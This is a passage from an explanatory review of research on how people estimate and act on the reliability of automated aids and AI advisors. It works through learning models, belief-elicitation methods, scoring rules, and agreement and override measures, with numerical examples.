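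The estimates were also somewhat related to behavior. Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own classification, as the override rule recommends. After a period of low reliability, however, perceived reliability and acceptance diverged, so a change in one no longer predicted a change in the other well.

### How one outcome changes an estimate

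Strickland and colleagues used the data from all three experiments to find out how people arrive at their estimates. They excluded 20 students whose answers suggested they weren't engaging with the question, and compared eight mathematical models on the remaining 240. Each model takes the aid's sequence of correct and incorrect answers and produces an expected estimate after each answer.

In the most orthodox statistical model, a person assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and counts every case equally. The belief is a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible reliability is, and the estimate is its average:

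estimate = (p + number correct) / (p + q + number of cases)

Here p and q describe the person's belief before seeing any cases, as if they had already seen the aid give p correct and q incorrect answers. With p and q both equal to 1, an aid that has been right 36 times out of 40 gets an estimate of 37/42, or about 88%. If it then makes an error, the estimate falls to 37/43, or about 86%. One error makes little difference after 40 cases and would make even less after 400, so a person who learned like this would show almost no recency effect after long experience.

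The delta rule gives recent cases more weight. "Delta" refers to the difference between what the person expected and what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the difference between the outcome and the current estimate that is added to the estimate, and it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a student's estimate is 0.80 and her learning rate is 0.20. If the aid makes an error, the difference is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. A fifth of that is −0.16, so the new estimate is 0.64. If the aid is correct, the difference is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A fifth of that is 0.04, so the new estimate is 0.84.

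The error moved her estimate four times as far as the success did, but the rule is not biased against the aid. If the aid is right 80% of the time, it has four successes for every error, so at an estimate of 0.80 the upward and downward steps balance on average. Anyone with a high estimate who learns this way will react more to an error than to a success, because the error is further from what they expected. A large drop after an error is therefore weak evidence that a person expected perfection.

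Applying the rule repeatedly produces a weighted average of everything the person has seen. After t cases, the estimate is:

estimate = (1 − α)^t × starting belief + Σ α(1 − α)^i × outcome i cases before the latest

The sum runs from the latest case (i = 0) back to the first (i = t − 1). With a learning rate of 0.20, the latest outcome has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%, so the last three cases account for almost half of the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.03, the last 23 cases account for half.

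A single learning rate can't easily explain both of the main results from the vessel experiments. A high rate reproduces the swings after individual outcomes but loses longer trends, while a low rate does the opposite. The two-kernel delta rule solves this with two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high rate. Under this rule, a person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a large difference may mean that the aid has changed.

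The next table applies this rule to three vessels. Both estimates start at 80%. The slow rate (0.03), fast rate (0.35) and threshold (31 points) are the averages Strickland and colleagues fitted to the group whose aid began at 90% reliability.

| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate the person reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
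| Wrong | 78% | 52% | 26 | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 34% | 41 | 34% |
| Correct | 76% | 57% | 19 | 76% |

The first error barely changes the reported estimate. The second raises the difference above the threshold, and the estimate falls by more than 40 points. One correct answer then brings it back to 76%. A person with a threshold of 20 points would have reported 52% after the first error, so two people with the same learning rates can respond quite differently to the same error.

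The slow rate also helps explain why estimates didn't reach the true value. At a rate of 0.03, the starting belief still makes up about 30% of the slow estimate after 40 vessels. That share is about two-thirds at a rate of 0.01, the average in three of the eight groups, and about 20% even at 0.04, the highest average in any group.

Starting beliefs therefore matter for a long time. In the start-low group, the fitted starting belief averaged 67%, although the aid was right only 55% of the time at first, so these students probably began by overestimating it. In the three groups that heard the aid had been 90% reliable, the average fitted starting belief was between 77% and 84%. These fitted values are approximate. The two groups in the one-shift experiment started with the same information, yet their fitted starting beliefs were 58% and 78%. Strickland and colleagues' plots suggest that the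 model slightly exaggerated the groups' differences on the first vessel.

### Which models fitted best

Strickland and colleagues scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable parameters. The two-kernel delta rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, the start-low group, one student with unusual answers strongly influenced the total. Without that student, the two-kernel rule had the best score in that group too.

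The results are less clear-cut for individuals. For 83% of students, one model was clearly better than the rest, but the best model differed between students. The table shows the share of these students for whom each model was best. Each range runs from the group with the lowest share to the group with the highest.

| Model | How the person arrives at an estimate | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
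| Two-kernel delta rule | Reports a slow estimate, or a fast one when the two differ a lot | 17–48% |
| Delta rule | Moves the estimate part of the way toward each outcome | 5–22% |
| Recency-weighted memory | Recalls one past case, usually a recent one | 0–26% |
| Last case or average | Uses either the latest case or the average of all cases | 0–17% |
| Change detection | Keeps the estimate until it seems wrong, then revises it | 4–37% |
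| Fixed reliability | Counts all cases equally | 0–9% |
| Matching sequences | Recalls what followed similar runs of outcomes | 0–4% |
| No updating | Keeps the same underlying estimate throughout | 4–47% |

In every group, the winning model best described fewer than half of these students. A smooth average curve can therefore hide people whose estimates jump, drift or don't change at all. The no-updating model did best in the small-drop group, where it fitted 47% of students. Some of them may not have been trying to learn, but a constant answer was also reasonable there. The aid was right 85% of the time over the whole session, so a student who always answered 85% was never more than 15 points off.

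The way students entered their answers may have influenced which model fit best. In an earlier experiment on probability learning by Gallistel and colleagues, the slider stayed at the person's previous answer. People tended to leave it there and occasionally make large changes, which favored a change-detection model. Forsgren and colleagues later argued that small updates had not been worth the effort of moving the slider, and found that delta rules could fit those data best once they accounted for this. Resetting the slider to 50 removes the incentive to leave it in place but may pull answers toward the middle. If students moved it only 90% of the way from 50 to what they believed, a belief of 90% would appear as 86%. Strickland and colleagues reran most of their models with an adjustment for distorted probabilities and still favored the two-kernel rule. This result supports their account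 of learning but doesn't establish that the level of the estimates was right.

### Noise in the answers

Strickland and colleagues treated each answer as the model's estimate plus random noise, and fitted the size of the noise for each student. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise under the two-kernel rule averaged between 0.10 and 0.21 in the eight groups, and was 0.14 in four of them. With noise of 0.14, a student whose belief stayed at 80% would answer below 66% or above 94% about a quarter of the time. The noise estimate may overstate how carelessly people answer, because it also includes any real changes in belief that the model missed.

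Noise can also make people seem to underestimate an aid's accuracy. Answers can't exceed 100%, so someone who believes an aid is very accurate has more room to err downward than upward. In the fitted model, noise of 0.14 lowers the average answer to about 87% when the belief is 95%, but only to about 74% when the belief is 75%. The upper limit could explain much of an apparent underestimate for a nearly perfect aid, but very little of one for the 75% reliable aid in the warehouse experiment, if answers there were about as noisy.

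### When to ask

Because estimates shift with the latest outcome, the result depends on when the researcher asks. Suppose a student follows the simple delta rule with a learning rate of 0.20 and starts a block of ten vessels with an estimate of 90%. The aid is right about nine of the ten. Her estimate at the end of the block is 96% if the error comes first and 79% if it comes last.

That difference could change whether a screener follows the aid. Under the assumptions of the simplest override rule, a screener who is 80% confident in her own judgment should follow an aid she believes is 96% reliable and override one she believes is 79% reliable. A researcher who asked for estimates only at the end of the block could conclude that two people held different views of the aid when they had only seen its one error at different times.

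Averaging the ten estimates reduces the problem. The averages are about 88% if the error comes first and 94% if it comes last, a difference of 6 or 7 points instead of 17. Averaging also reduces noise. If the noise in each answer is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.14, the standard deviation for an average of ten is about 0.04.

Averaging estimates over a long period can hide whether a person noticed changes in the aid's reliability. In the alternating experiment, a student who tracked every shift between 95% and 55% perfectly would average 75% over the session, as would a student who ignored the aid and answered 75% every time. The block has to be short enough that the aid's reliability, and the person's belief about it, stay roughly constant within it.

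When to ask also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. To predict whether someone will override the aid on the next case, the researcher needs the estimate given just before that case, even if a recent error has lowered it. An average over a block is a better measure of what someone thinks of the aid in general. In either case, the researcher should record whether the aid's last answer was right, because estimates collected only after errors would make people look more pessimistic about the aid than they are for most of the session. Strickland and colleagues made this distinction when they checked their model's fit, averaging the estimates that followed correct advice separately from those that followed errors.

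## Whether a reported percentage is what the person believes

A percentage estimate is in the right unit for the override rule, but the question may be about a different probability from the one the researcher wants. People may also report a number that differs from what they believe because they round it, repeat their last answer to save effort, or stay near the middle of the scale to be safe.

### What each question asks for

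The table shows four ways to word the question. The last column shows how a perfectly informed screener would answer about an explosives detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, when 5% of bags contain a target.

| Question | What it asks for | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often has the detector been correct so far? | The share of past cases | 90% |
| How likely is it to be correct on the next bag? | The probability for one future case | 90% |
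| Out of the next 100 bags, how many will it classify correctly? | The expected count in a series of cases | 90 |
| When it raises an alarm, how likely is the alarm to be correct? | The positive predictive value | 32% |

The first three answers match only because this detector never changes. Suppose another aid is right on 38 of its first 40 cases, then develops a fault and is right on 11 of the next 20. It has been right on 49 of 60 cases, or 82%, but someone who has noticed the fault should put its chance of being right on the next case at about 55%. If a researcher asked how often the aid had been right so far and compared the answer with its current reliability, a person who correctly answered 82% would appear to overestimate the aid by 27 points.

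A question about the next case can also be ambiguous. If a screener is already looking at a cluttered bag, she may answer for that bag rather than for bags in general. The students in the vessel experiments answered before the next vessel appeared, so they had no specific vessel to judge.

Asking people how many times an aid was right avoids the word "probability", but the measure is coarse when the aid made only a few attempts. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people how many of an AI's five guesses were correct. That allows only six answers, 20 percentage points apart, so someone who believes the AI is right 70% of the time has to choose between 60% and 80%.

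It is less clear how much a change of wording shifts people's answers when the right answer stays the same. Strickland and colleagues and Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, both asked about the next case, but neither team tried a second wording on the same task. The effect of the slider's starting point is also uncertain, because the slider always started at 50 in the vessel experiments. An experimenter could test this effect by starting the slider at a random position each time and checking whether answers shift with it.

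### Belief reports after every outcome

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 US adults online to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied at random.

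On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. They also reported how confident they were in their own ability to do the task.

To compare these estimates with what Bayes' rule prescribes, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held the starting belief. So before each task they asked what the person would estimate if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would estimate if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and answers 64% and 54%. Their starting belief carries as much weight as nine observed cases, 5.4 of them correct, because one more success would make 6.4/10, or 64%, and one more error would make 5.4/10, or 54%. Adding the AI's later successes and errors to these nine cases gives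 the Bayesian estimate after each trial, as in the fixed-reliability model from the vessel experiments.

On average, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as this benchmark predicts. The slope, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, was between 0.47 and 0.52, depending on how the researchers treated unusable answers to the hypothetical questions. The person in the example would lower her estimate by about 3 points after a first error instead of 6. If the AI got three of ten grammar trials right, the Bayesian estimate would end at 44% and hers at about 52%. The Bayesian estimate would still be 14 points above the true 30% because the initial belief counts as much as nine trials, almost as many as the ten observed.

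This sluggishness is compatible with the recency effect in the vessel experiments. The benchmark moves less with each new case, so an adjustment of the same size can be too small early on and too large later.

The benchmark also relies on people's predictions about how they would react. If someone starts at 60% and expects to move to 80% after one correct answer, their starting belief has only as much weight as one observed case, so the benchmark updates are very large. If people exaggerate their reactions when answering the hypothetical questions, they will seem to learn too slowly even when their learning is reasonable. Many people found these questions hard to answer coherently, and the strictest quality check left only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates for the analysis.

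In the main analysis, a final estimate that was 10 points higher on one task went with a starting estimate that was 3 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carried their belief about the AI from one task to the next. But optimists probably give high estimates on every task, which would produce this pattern without any carry-over. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This result is biased downward, however, because the analysis uses just two task changes per person and a high starting estimate on the second task also tends to raise the final estimate there.

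The random task order offers a cleaner test, because the accuracy people had just experienced was a matter of chance. For each 10 points of accuracy on the previous task, people started the next one about 0.9 points higher. Someone coming from the image questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone coming from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. Some carry-over seems real, but it is small. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because an AI that has just failed at one task may well be worse than average at another, although the researchers' benchmark for a rational person is a complete reset.

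Starting estimates were also higher among people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation, by about 8 percentage points for each additional point on a five-point scale of that tendency. The percentage people give before they have seen an aid work may therefore depend more on their general attitudes than on the aid.

The estimates predicted what people chose. In the analysis with both belief and self-confidence, each 10 points of believed AI accuracy raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and each 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. When the researchers left belief out, each 10 points of self-confidence lowered the odds by about 11%. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence did not predict delegation once they controlled for belief, but their results tables show that it did. Someone who chooses by comparing believed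 AI accuracy with self-confidence should give the two equal and opposite weight, and the weights were close to that (1.92 for belief and −1.54 for confidence, each with a standard error of about 0.3).

However, reported belief was much more weakly linked to choices than the override rule predicts. With these weights, a person who lets the AI answer half the time at a reported belief of 50% would let it answer about 68% of the time at 90%. If her confidence in herself stayed at 70%, the rule predicts that she would go from never letting the AI answer to always letting it. People may like answering for themselves, which could explain part of the gap. Imprecise reports of belief probably contribute too, because they make the effect of belief look weaker than it is.

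### Reports that stay the same

In August 2026 the same three researchers published a reanalysis of these data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which changes how to interpret the slow updating. People repeated their previous estimate exactly after 67.3% of trials, and their new estimate was less than 5 points from the previous one after 76.4%. The average slope of about one half therefore combines many reports that didn't change with a smaller number that changed a lot.

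When the researchers recalculated the slope from all the reports they could compare with the benchmark, it was 0.494. When they used only reports that had changed, it was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1. But the second calculation selected reports by whether they had changed, and change was what the researchers were measuring. Leaving out the reports that had not changed is bound to make the changes look larger, so the higher slope does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

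Suppose four people see an error that should lower their estimates by 6 points under Bayes' rule. Their beliefs fall by 0, 2, 4 and 6 points, an average of 3, but each person changes their reported estimate only if their belief has moved by at least 5 points. Three reports therefore stay the same and one falls by 6, the full Bayesian amount, even though the group's beliefs moved by only half that on average. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues present the 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as a rate of learning.

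A person may report the same percentage as before for several reasons. The belief may not have changed. The person may have rounded it. If a belief falls from 80% to 78%, 76% and then 74%, someone who rounds to the nearest ten will report 80, 80, 80 and 70. The reports miss the first two changes and show the third, of 2 points, as a drop of 10. Or the person may have stopped paying attention to the question and repeated the last answer, which is easy to do when asked for the thirtieth time.

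The data don't settle whether reported percentages match what people believe. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from the person's estimate, so people weren't skipping the question purely at random. Rounding would produce this pattern, and so would beliefs that change only after a surprise. About 37% of reports changed on each of the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% on later ones. Fatigue or increasingly stable beliefs could explain the decline.

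Some participants never changed their estimate on any task, even though their first estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, almost the same as everyone else's (30.5). The others had reduced their error to 21.1 points by the end of a task. A researcher who took the unchanged estimates at face value would conclude that these participants had learned nothing. That conclusion would probably be wrong if they had also begun to answer for themselves after a run of AI errors, because their choices would have revealed a change that their reports did not. Biswas and colleagues didn't model reports and choices together, but they recommend doing so in future work.

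### Paying for accurate answers

People who gain nothing from a careful answer may not give one, so economists often pay for accuracy. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule. Let q be the reported probability that the aid's next answer is correct, written as a fraction, and let the maximum payment be one dollar. The person receives:

1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the aid is correct

1 − q² dollars if the aid is wrong

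The table shows the payments for someone who believes the aid is right 80% of the time.

| Reported probability | Payment if the aid is correct | Payment if it is wrong | Average payment she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 83 cents |
| 80% | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
| 90% | 99 cents | 19 cents | 83 cents |
| 100% | 100 cents | 0 cents | 80 cents |

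A person expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, whatever that belief is. If she believes the probability is b and reports q, her expected payment is 1 − b(1 − b) − (q − b)². Her report doesn't affect b(1 − b), and (q − b)² is zero only when q equals b.

By the same formula, a report that is 10 points off costs her only 1 cent on average, and one that is 3 points off costs less than a tenth of a cent. The rule therefore gives people almost no reason to report small changes in belief, so it wouldn't do much to prevent the flat reports in Biswas and colleagues' data.

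Another weakness is that the rule assumes people care only about the average payment. A report of 50% guarantees 75 cents, while an honest report of 80% could leave her with 36. Someone who dislikes risk may accept a lower average payment for more safety. For example, if the value she places on money grows with its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before, her best report is about 74% rather than 80%.

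Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to solve this problem. Under the rule, a person's report determines her chance of winning a fixed prize rather than how many cents she receives. If she reports 80%, she has a 96% chance of winning if the aid is correct and a 36% chance if it is wrong. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, she can't secure a middle amount by reporting cautiously, and an honest report gives her the best overall chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk.

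Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. The researchers could identify false reports because they told participants the objective probability of an event before asking for a report. Participants who received full information about the incentives reported falsely more often than those who received less, and the false reports tended toward the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the payment schemes, without reporting a belief, most did not pick the one with the best chance of winning. Participants may have favored reports near 50% because these offer a decent chance of the prize whether or not the event occurs.

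Most useful aids are right well over half the time, so if the payment meant to make people's answers accurate instead pulled them toward 50%, people would seem to underestimate the aids. One precaution is to tell participants that honest reporting maximizes their chance of being paid, and to show the formula only to those who ask.

### Asking before or after people use the AI

Bhattacharya and colleagues checked whether payment and timing changed people's stated beliefs about an AI. Participants read transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Each participant guessed the real person in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could keep their own answer or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Only some groups learned its accuracy before deciding.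 A correct final answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned three dollars.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked at the end how many of the AI's guesses had been correct, and they paid nothing for accuracy. The 274 people who hadn't learned the AI's accuracy answered 2.80 out of 5 on average. The researchers asked another 91 people before showing them the AI's guesses and paid $1.50 for the exact number. This group's average was 3.16. The median was 3 in both groups, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). The researchers conclude that beliefs were similar regardless of payment and timing.

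That conclusion is a little too strong. The test the researchers used is not very sensitive when there are only six possible answers. The averages differ by 0.36, or about 7 percentage points, which is roughly two and a half standard errors given the spread of the answers. Another 90 people who answered at the early point, also for payment, averaged 3.20. So people who answered early and for money probably gave slightly higher numbers. The researchers changed the timing and the payment together, so it is impossible to tell which was responsible, or whether one raised the answers and the other lowered them.

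Paying for the exact number also differs from a scoring rule because it rewards people for reporting the most likely count, not a probability. If a person thinks each guess has the same independent chance of being right, the most likely count is 3 whenever that chance is between 50% and 67%. The median answer of 3 could therefore come from people with quite different beliefs.

Even so, people's answers were related to their behavior. Among participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy, each additional guess they thought the AI had got right was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point higher probability of switching on a transcript, after controlling for their confidence and how difficult they found the transcript. These participants switched on about 24% of all transcripts, so the difference of about 9 points between expecting two correct guesses and expecting four is substantial.

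Telling people the AI's true accuracy provided a further check. People in every group expected it to be right on about three of the five. If they acted on that belief, learning the truth should have made them switch less when the AI was worse than expected and made little difference when it was as good as expected. The table shows both patterns.

| AI's true accuracy | Switched, accuracy unknown | Switched, accuracy known |
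|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

The 2-point drop in the last row was not statistically significant, while the other two were. This supports the stated beliefs as an average for the group, but it is weaker evidence about individuals, because someone who had switched often might have claimed at the end that the AI was good to justify switching. The researchers asked the question last because they worried about the opposite effect, that people who had just stated a belief would then act to match it. With the least accurate AI, asking first did significantly change how often people switched.

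A researcher therefore has to choose between asking for the percentage before participants make their choices, which may change those choices, and asking afterward, when the choices may have influenced the belief. Asking a random half of the participants before and the other half afterward lets the researcher estimate the size of both effects, provided that the payment is the same for everyone.

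## Agreement, switching and override rates

A reported percentage may not match what a person believes, so some researchers prefer to measure behavior. Following or overriding an aid affects how well people do the task, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. Researchers summarize these choices in many ways, and the same person can look very dependent on an aid by one measure and fairly independent by another.

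### The measures on one set of trials

Suppose a screener examines 100 bags, half of which contain a target. For each bag, she gives a first answer, sees the aid's output and then gives a final answer. Her first answer is right for 80 bags, the aid is right for 90, and their errors are independent. She always keeps her answer when the aid agrees with it.

| Bag | First answer | Aid | Number of bags | Switched to the aid's answer |
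|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Present | Alarm | 36 | |
| Target | Present | All-clear | 4 | 1 |
| Target | Absent | Alarm | 9 | 6 |
| Target | Absent | All-clear | 1 | |
| Harmless | Present | Alarm | 1 | |
| Harmless | Present | All-clear | 9 | 4 |
| Harmless | Absent | Alarm | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless | Absent | All-clear | 36 | |

She and the aid disagree on 26 bags, and she switches to the aid's answer on 12 of them. Ten of the switches correct a mistake and two introduce one, so her final answers are right for 88 bags. The next table shows the most common measures of her behavior.

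| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the aid's ÷ all cases | 86/100 = 86% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the aid's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 12/26 = 46% |
| Override rate | First answers kept against the aid ÷ initial disagreements | 14/26 = 54% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 4/10 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | Correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice | 8/90 = 9% |
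| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the aid was right at first | 10/18 = 56% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 6/8 = 75% |
| Compliance | "Present" answers after an alarm ÷ all alarms | 44/50 = 88% |
| Reliance (narrow sense) | "Absent" answers after an all-clear ÷ all all-clears | 42/50 = 84% |

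The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from a 2004 paper by Meyer. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) applies both terms whether or not the aid is right. The four measures above compliance and reliance in the table depend on who was right, so researchers use them to judge whether people follow the right advice.

Researchers also use the same name for different calculations. The table's figure for over-reliance includes two bags on which the screener had already made the same mistake as the aid before she saw its output. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis count only the cases in which the person changed a correct first answer to a wrong one, and divide by all initial disagreements. That gives 2/26, or 8%, instead of 40%. Their formula for under-reliance gives 8/26, or 31%, instead of 9%. The screener's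 main fault is therefore accepting bad advice under the table's formulas, but rejecting good advice under theirs.

None of these measures suits a task in which the answer is a number, because people can move part of the way toward the aid. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

If a person values a house at $300,000, the aid estimates $340,000 and the person settles on $310,000, the weight is 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would make the weight 4 in this example.

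### How much evidence a person requires

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, provides another measure. It assumes that the screener gets some amount of evidence for a target from the image, and answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. If she takes the aid into account, she should require less evidence after an alarm and more after an all-clear. Researchers estimate the criterion, c, from the share of target bags she calls "present" (H) and the share of harmless bags she calls "present" (F):

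c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative criterion, c, means the screener leans toward answering "present". After alarms, the screener in the example calls 42 of 45 target bags and 2 of 5 harmless bags "present", which gives a criterion of −0.62. After all-clears, she calls 3 of 5 target bags and 5 of 45 harmless bags "present", which gives 0.48. The aid's output shifts her criterion by about 1.1. A real experiment would need many more trials, because two of these four proportions come from only five bags each.

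The best possible shift depends on the aid's predictive values. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the rule for equally serious errors. If p is the probability of a target given the aid's output, the person should answer "present" when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless bag. After an alarm that is right 90% of the time, this ratio is 1/9. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the person's sensitivity, d′, which measures how well she can tell the two kinds of bag apart. For her unaided answers, d′ equals z(H) − z(F), or 1.68 if she is right on 80% of each kind. The best criterion is therefore about −1.31 after an alarm and 1.31 after an all-clear, a shift of 2.6. The screener shifted less than half as far. Bartlett and McCarley report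 that people in earlier experiments also shifted in the right direction, but too little.

Too small a shift doesn't show that people underrate the aid, or even that they adjust their criterion, the amount of evidence they require. As Bartlett and McCarley point out, any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce an apparent shift. Suppose the screener never changes her criterion, but tosses a coin to decide whenever the aid contradicts her. She would say "present" for 90% of target bags and 60% of harmless ones after an alarm, and for 40% and 10% after an all-clear. The formula would give a shift of about 1.5.

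### Agreement without influence

The screener's agreement rate was 86%, but her first answers already matched the aid's on 74 of the 100 bags. A person who is right 80% of the time and never looks at a 90% reliable aid still agrees with it 74% of the time, because both are right in 72% of cases (0.80 × 0.90) and both are wrong in 2% (0.20 × 0.10). A researcher who took agreement as a sign of belief might conclude that this person thought the aid was right about three-quarters of the time, even if they didn't know the aid was there.

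This baseline rises with a person's skill. If two people ignore the same aid, one who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on 58% of cases, and one who is right 95% of the time will agree with it on 86%. If agreement were taken as a measure of dependence, the more skilled person would seem to depend on the aid more. The baseline also changes if the errors are not independent. If the aid errs only on bags that the 80% accurate screener also gets wrong, she will agree with it on 90% of bags without looking at it.

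Compliance and reliance have the same problem, and rare targets make it worse. Suppose only 5% of bags contain a target, and the aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. A screener who ignores the aid and correctly judges 80% of the bags with a target and 80% of those without will answer "present" after 39% of its alarms and "absent" after 80% of its all-clears. She would appear to distrust the alarms and trust the all-clears, as someone who had noticed the aid's many false alarms might.

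In an experiment reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten reviews, and answered again. Their final answers matched the AI's in 66% of cases, but they switched in only 31% of initial disagreements. These averages suggest that much of the agreement existed before participants saw any advice. If the averages described a single person who never moved away from an AI that agreed with her, her first answers would already have matched the AI's in about 51% of cases, because 51% plus 31% of the remaining 49% is 66%. That initial agreement would be more than three-quarters of her final agreement.

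### One answer or two

He and colleagues could calculate a switch rate because they recorded people's answers both before and after the advice. In a one-answer design, people see the case and the advice together and answer once. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used two or more steps and four asked for a single answer, with some studies using both designs.

In a one-answer design, nobody knows which cases would have started as disagreements. A researcher can estimate the switch rate by having people do some cases without the aid and working out how often they would agree with it by chance:

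switch rate = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the screener in the example, the switch rate is (86% − 74%) / 26%, or 46%, which is correct because her errors are independent of the aid's. If the true chance agreement were 80%, the switch rate would be only 30%. A researcher who assumed independence would still calculate 46% and overstate her dependence on the aid by half.

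Another approach is to compare people's accuracy when the aid is right and when it is wrong. Someone who ignores the aid should do about equally well either way if their errors are independent of the aid's, while someone who follows it will do worse when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this with students who had to decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. A cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than guessing. In sessions with only one figure, students were significantly more accurate when the 82% figure was right than when it was wrong. The difference was not significant for the 50% figure, so they seem to have largely ignored it.

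In a second experiment, the figures appeared in random order. Right suggestions again led to more accurate answers than wrong ones, but Zhang and colleagues no longer found that the size of this effect depended on which figure made the suggestion. The students may not have learned which figure was better, or they may have known but had no time to use that knowledge. Their answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

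Zhang and colleagues also excluded four of the 36 students in the first experiment because those four were right less than half the time when the better figure gave wrong suggestions on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that they were not engaging with the task. But a student who trusted the figure and always followed it would also have been right less than half the time, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people who depended on it most.

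Asking people for an answer before they see the advice shows whether they initially disagreed with it, but it may also change what they do. They have had to think about the case, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. According to Raees and Papangelis's summary, techniques that make people think before they accept advice, known as cognitive forcing, led them to rely on AI more appropriately. Switch rates from two-answer experiments may therefore be a poor guide to jobs where the advice arrives with the case. For example, an explosives detector that frames part of an X-ray image as soon as the image appears gives the screener no chance to form an opinion first.

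### Why equal beliefs can lead to different override rates

Switch and override rates leave out the agreement that would have happened anyway, but they still don't measure how reliable people think the aid is. Suppose a trainee screener and an experienced colleague both think the aid is right 75% of the time, and both follow the simplest override rule exactly. When the aid contradicts them, the trainee is more than 75% confident in her own answer on 20% of the bags, and her colleague on 60%. They will override the aid at those rates, although they hold the same belief about its reliability.

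The colleague may be confident because she is more skilled, has an easier set of bags or overestimates herself, but her override rate would be the same in each case. It would also stay the same if she came to think the aid was 90% reliable, as long as her confidence was never between 75% and 90%.

Zhang and colleagues' first experiment fits this account. Averaged over both figures, the students' accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points between right and wrong suggestions on difficult shapes, but by only 4 on easy ones. Students were probably less sure of themselves on the difficult shapes, so the suggestions influenced them more. They may also have thought the figures were better at difficult shapes than at easy ones, and the accuracy data can't rule this out.

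A heavy workload can also change how often people use an aid. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on automation more under time pressure, perhaps because they had less time to examine the cases themselves. Patton found that making a simulated warehouse task harder had no effect on how often people chose to use automation, but in a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and the hardest of four levels. In a third experiment, automation use depended on how demanding people felt the work was, so an experimenter who records only the official difficulty of a task could miss part of the effect.

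Checking advice also takes effort, so people may accept advice they doubt if checking isn't worth it. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People were less likely to accept wrong advice when a correct answer was worth much more to them than the effort it took. Someone might therefore check whether an AI has made an email to her boss sound unprofessional, but accept its assessment of a tweet's mood, even if she thinks the AI is equally accurate at both.

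Accountability can also reduce switching. In Almog's experiment, freelance workers switched less often when a future evaluator could see how often they did so.

### Probability matching

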